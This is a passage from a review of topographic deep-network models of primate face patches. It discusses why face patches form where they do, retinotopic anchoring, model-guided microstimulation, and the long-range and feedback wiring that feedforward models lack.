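Face areas occupy similar places in different individuals, but a smoothness loss depends only on the distances between units, so on a uniform sheet a face patch could form anywhere. This is clearest in Keller and colleagues' model, which uses a grid whose opposite edges join. The clusters keep their relative positions, but the whole pattern could shift in any direction without changing how well the model fits. In people, face patches in the VTC also lie closer to the side of the brain than place patches do, but Margalit and colleagues did not see this in their model.

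Arcaro and Livingstone propose that the map of the visual field present at birth anchors the layout of face patches, with faces having an initial advantage near the centre of gaze. Convolutional networks are badly suited to testing this because each filter is the same across the whole picture and can't specialize in what usually appears at the centre. The network in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* doesn't share weights across positions. Its units became tuned to where things tend to occur in a picture, and its maps differed markedly between the centre and the edges. It is therefore a better starting point for testing whether face selectivity develops in the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze.

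Researchers can also align a model with an individual brain after training. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used electrode arrays in monkey IT to record responses to 4,000 generated images, then tried a simulated array at many positions on a topographic network's sheet and compared its responses with the real array's, site by site. This makes the model useful for planning where to stimulate, but the position is chosen using the monkey's own data, so a good match is no evidence that the model can predict where a patch will form.

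### Long-range wiring

The macaque face patches also belong to a network that extends beyond the visual cortex. *Face Patch Resting State Networks Link Face Processing to Social Cognition* examined which areas' activity rises and falls with that of the patches. The patches shared links to the lateral prefrontal cortex, which also contains face-selective neurons, and to premotor areas, which help guide movement. The researchers could identify the PL patch in only some of the animals, so the number of patches is not completely fixed.

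Signals between patches travel in more than one direction. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* reports experiments that used a drug to inactivate ML, MF, AL and AF, singly and in pairs, and measured the effects on the other patches and on the amygdala. In the feedforward models, an AM-like cluster in a late layer could not influence an ML-like cluster in an earlier one. The models also have no amygdala or prefrontal cortex to which a face patch could connect. If such connections help determine where patches form, as some neuroscientists think, a rule about neighbours on a single sheet can't capture their influence.

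A newer paper, *Structured interconnectivity optimizes neural geometry for balancing specificity and generalization*, adds part of the missing wiring. It starts from a self-organising map of AlexNet's features and adds sideways connections whose lengths are based on measurements from real brains. The category regions are on the map before these connections are added, so the model can show how such wiring affects object recognition but not whether it creates the patches.
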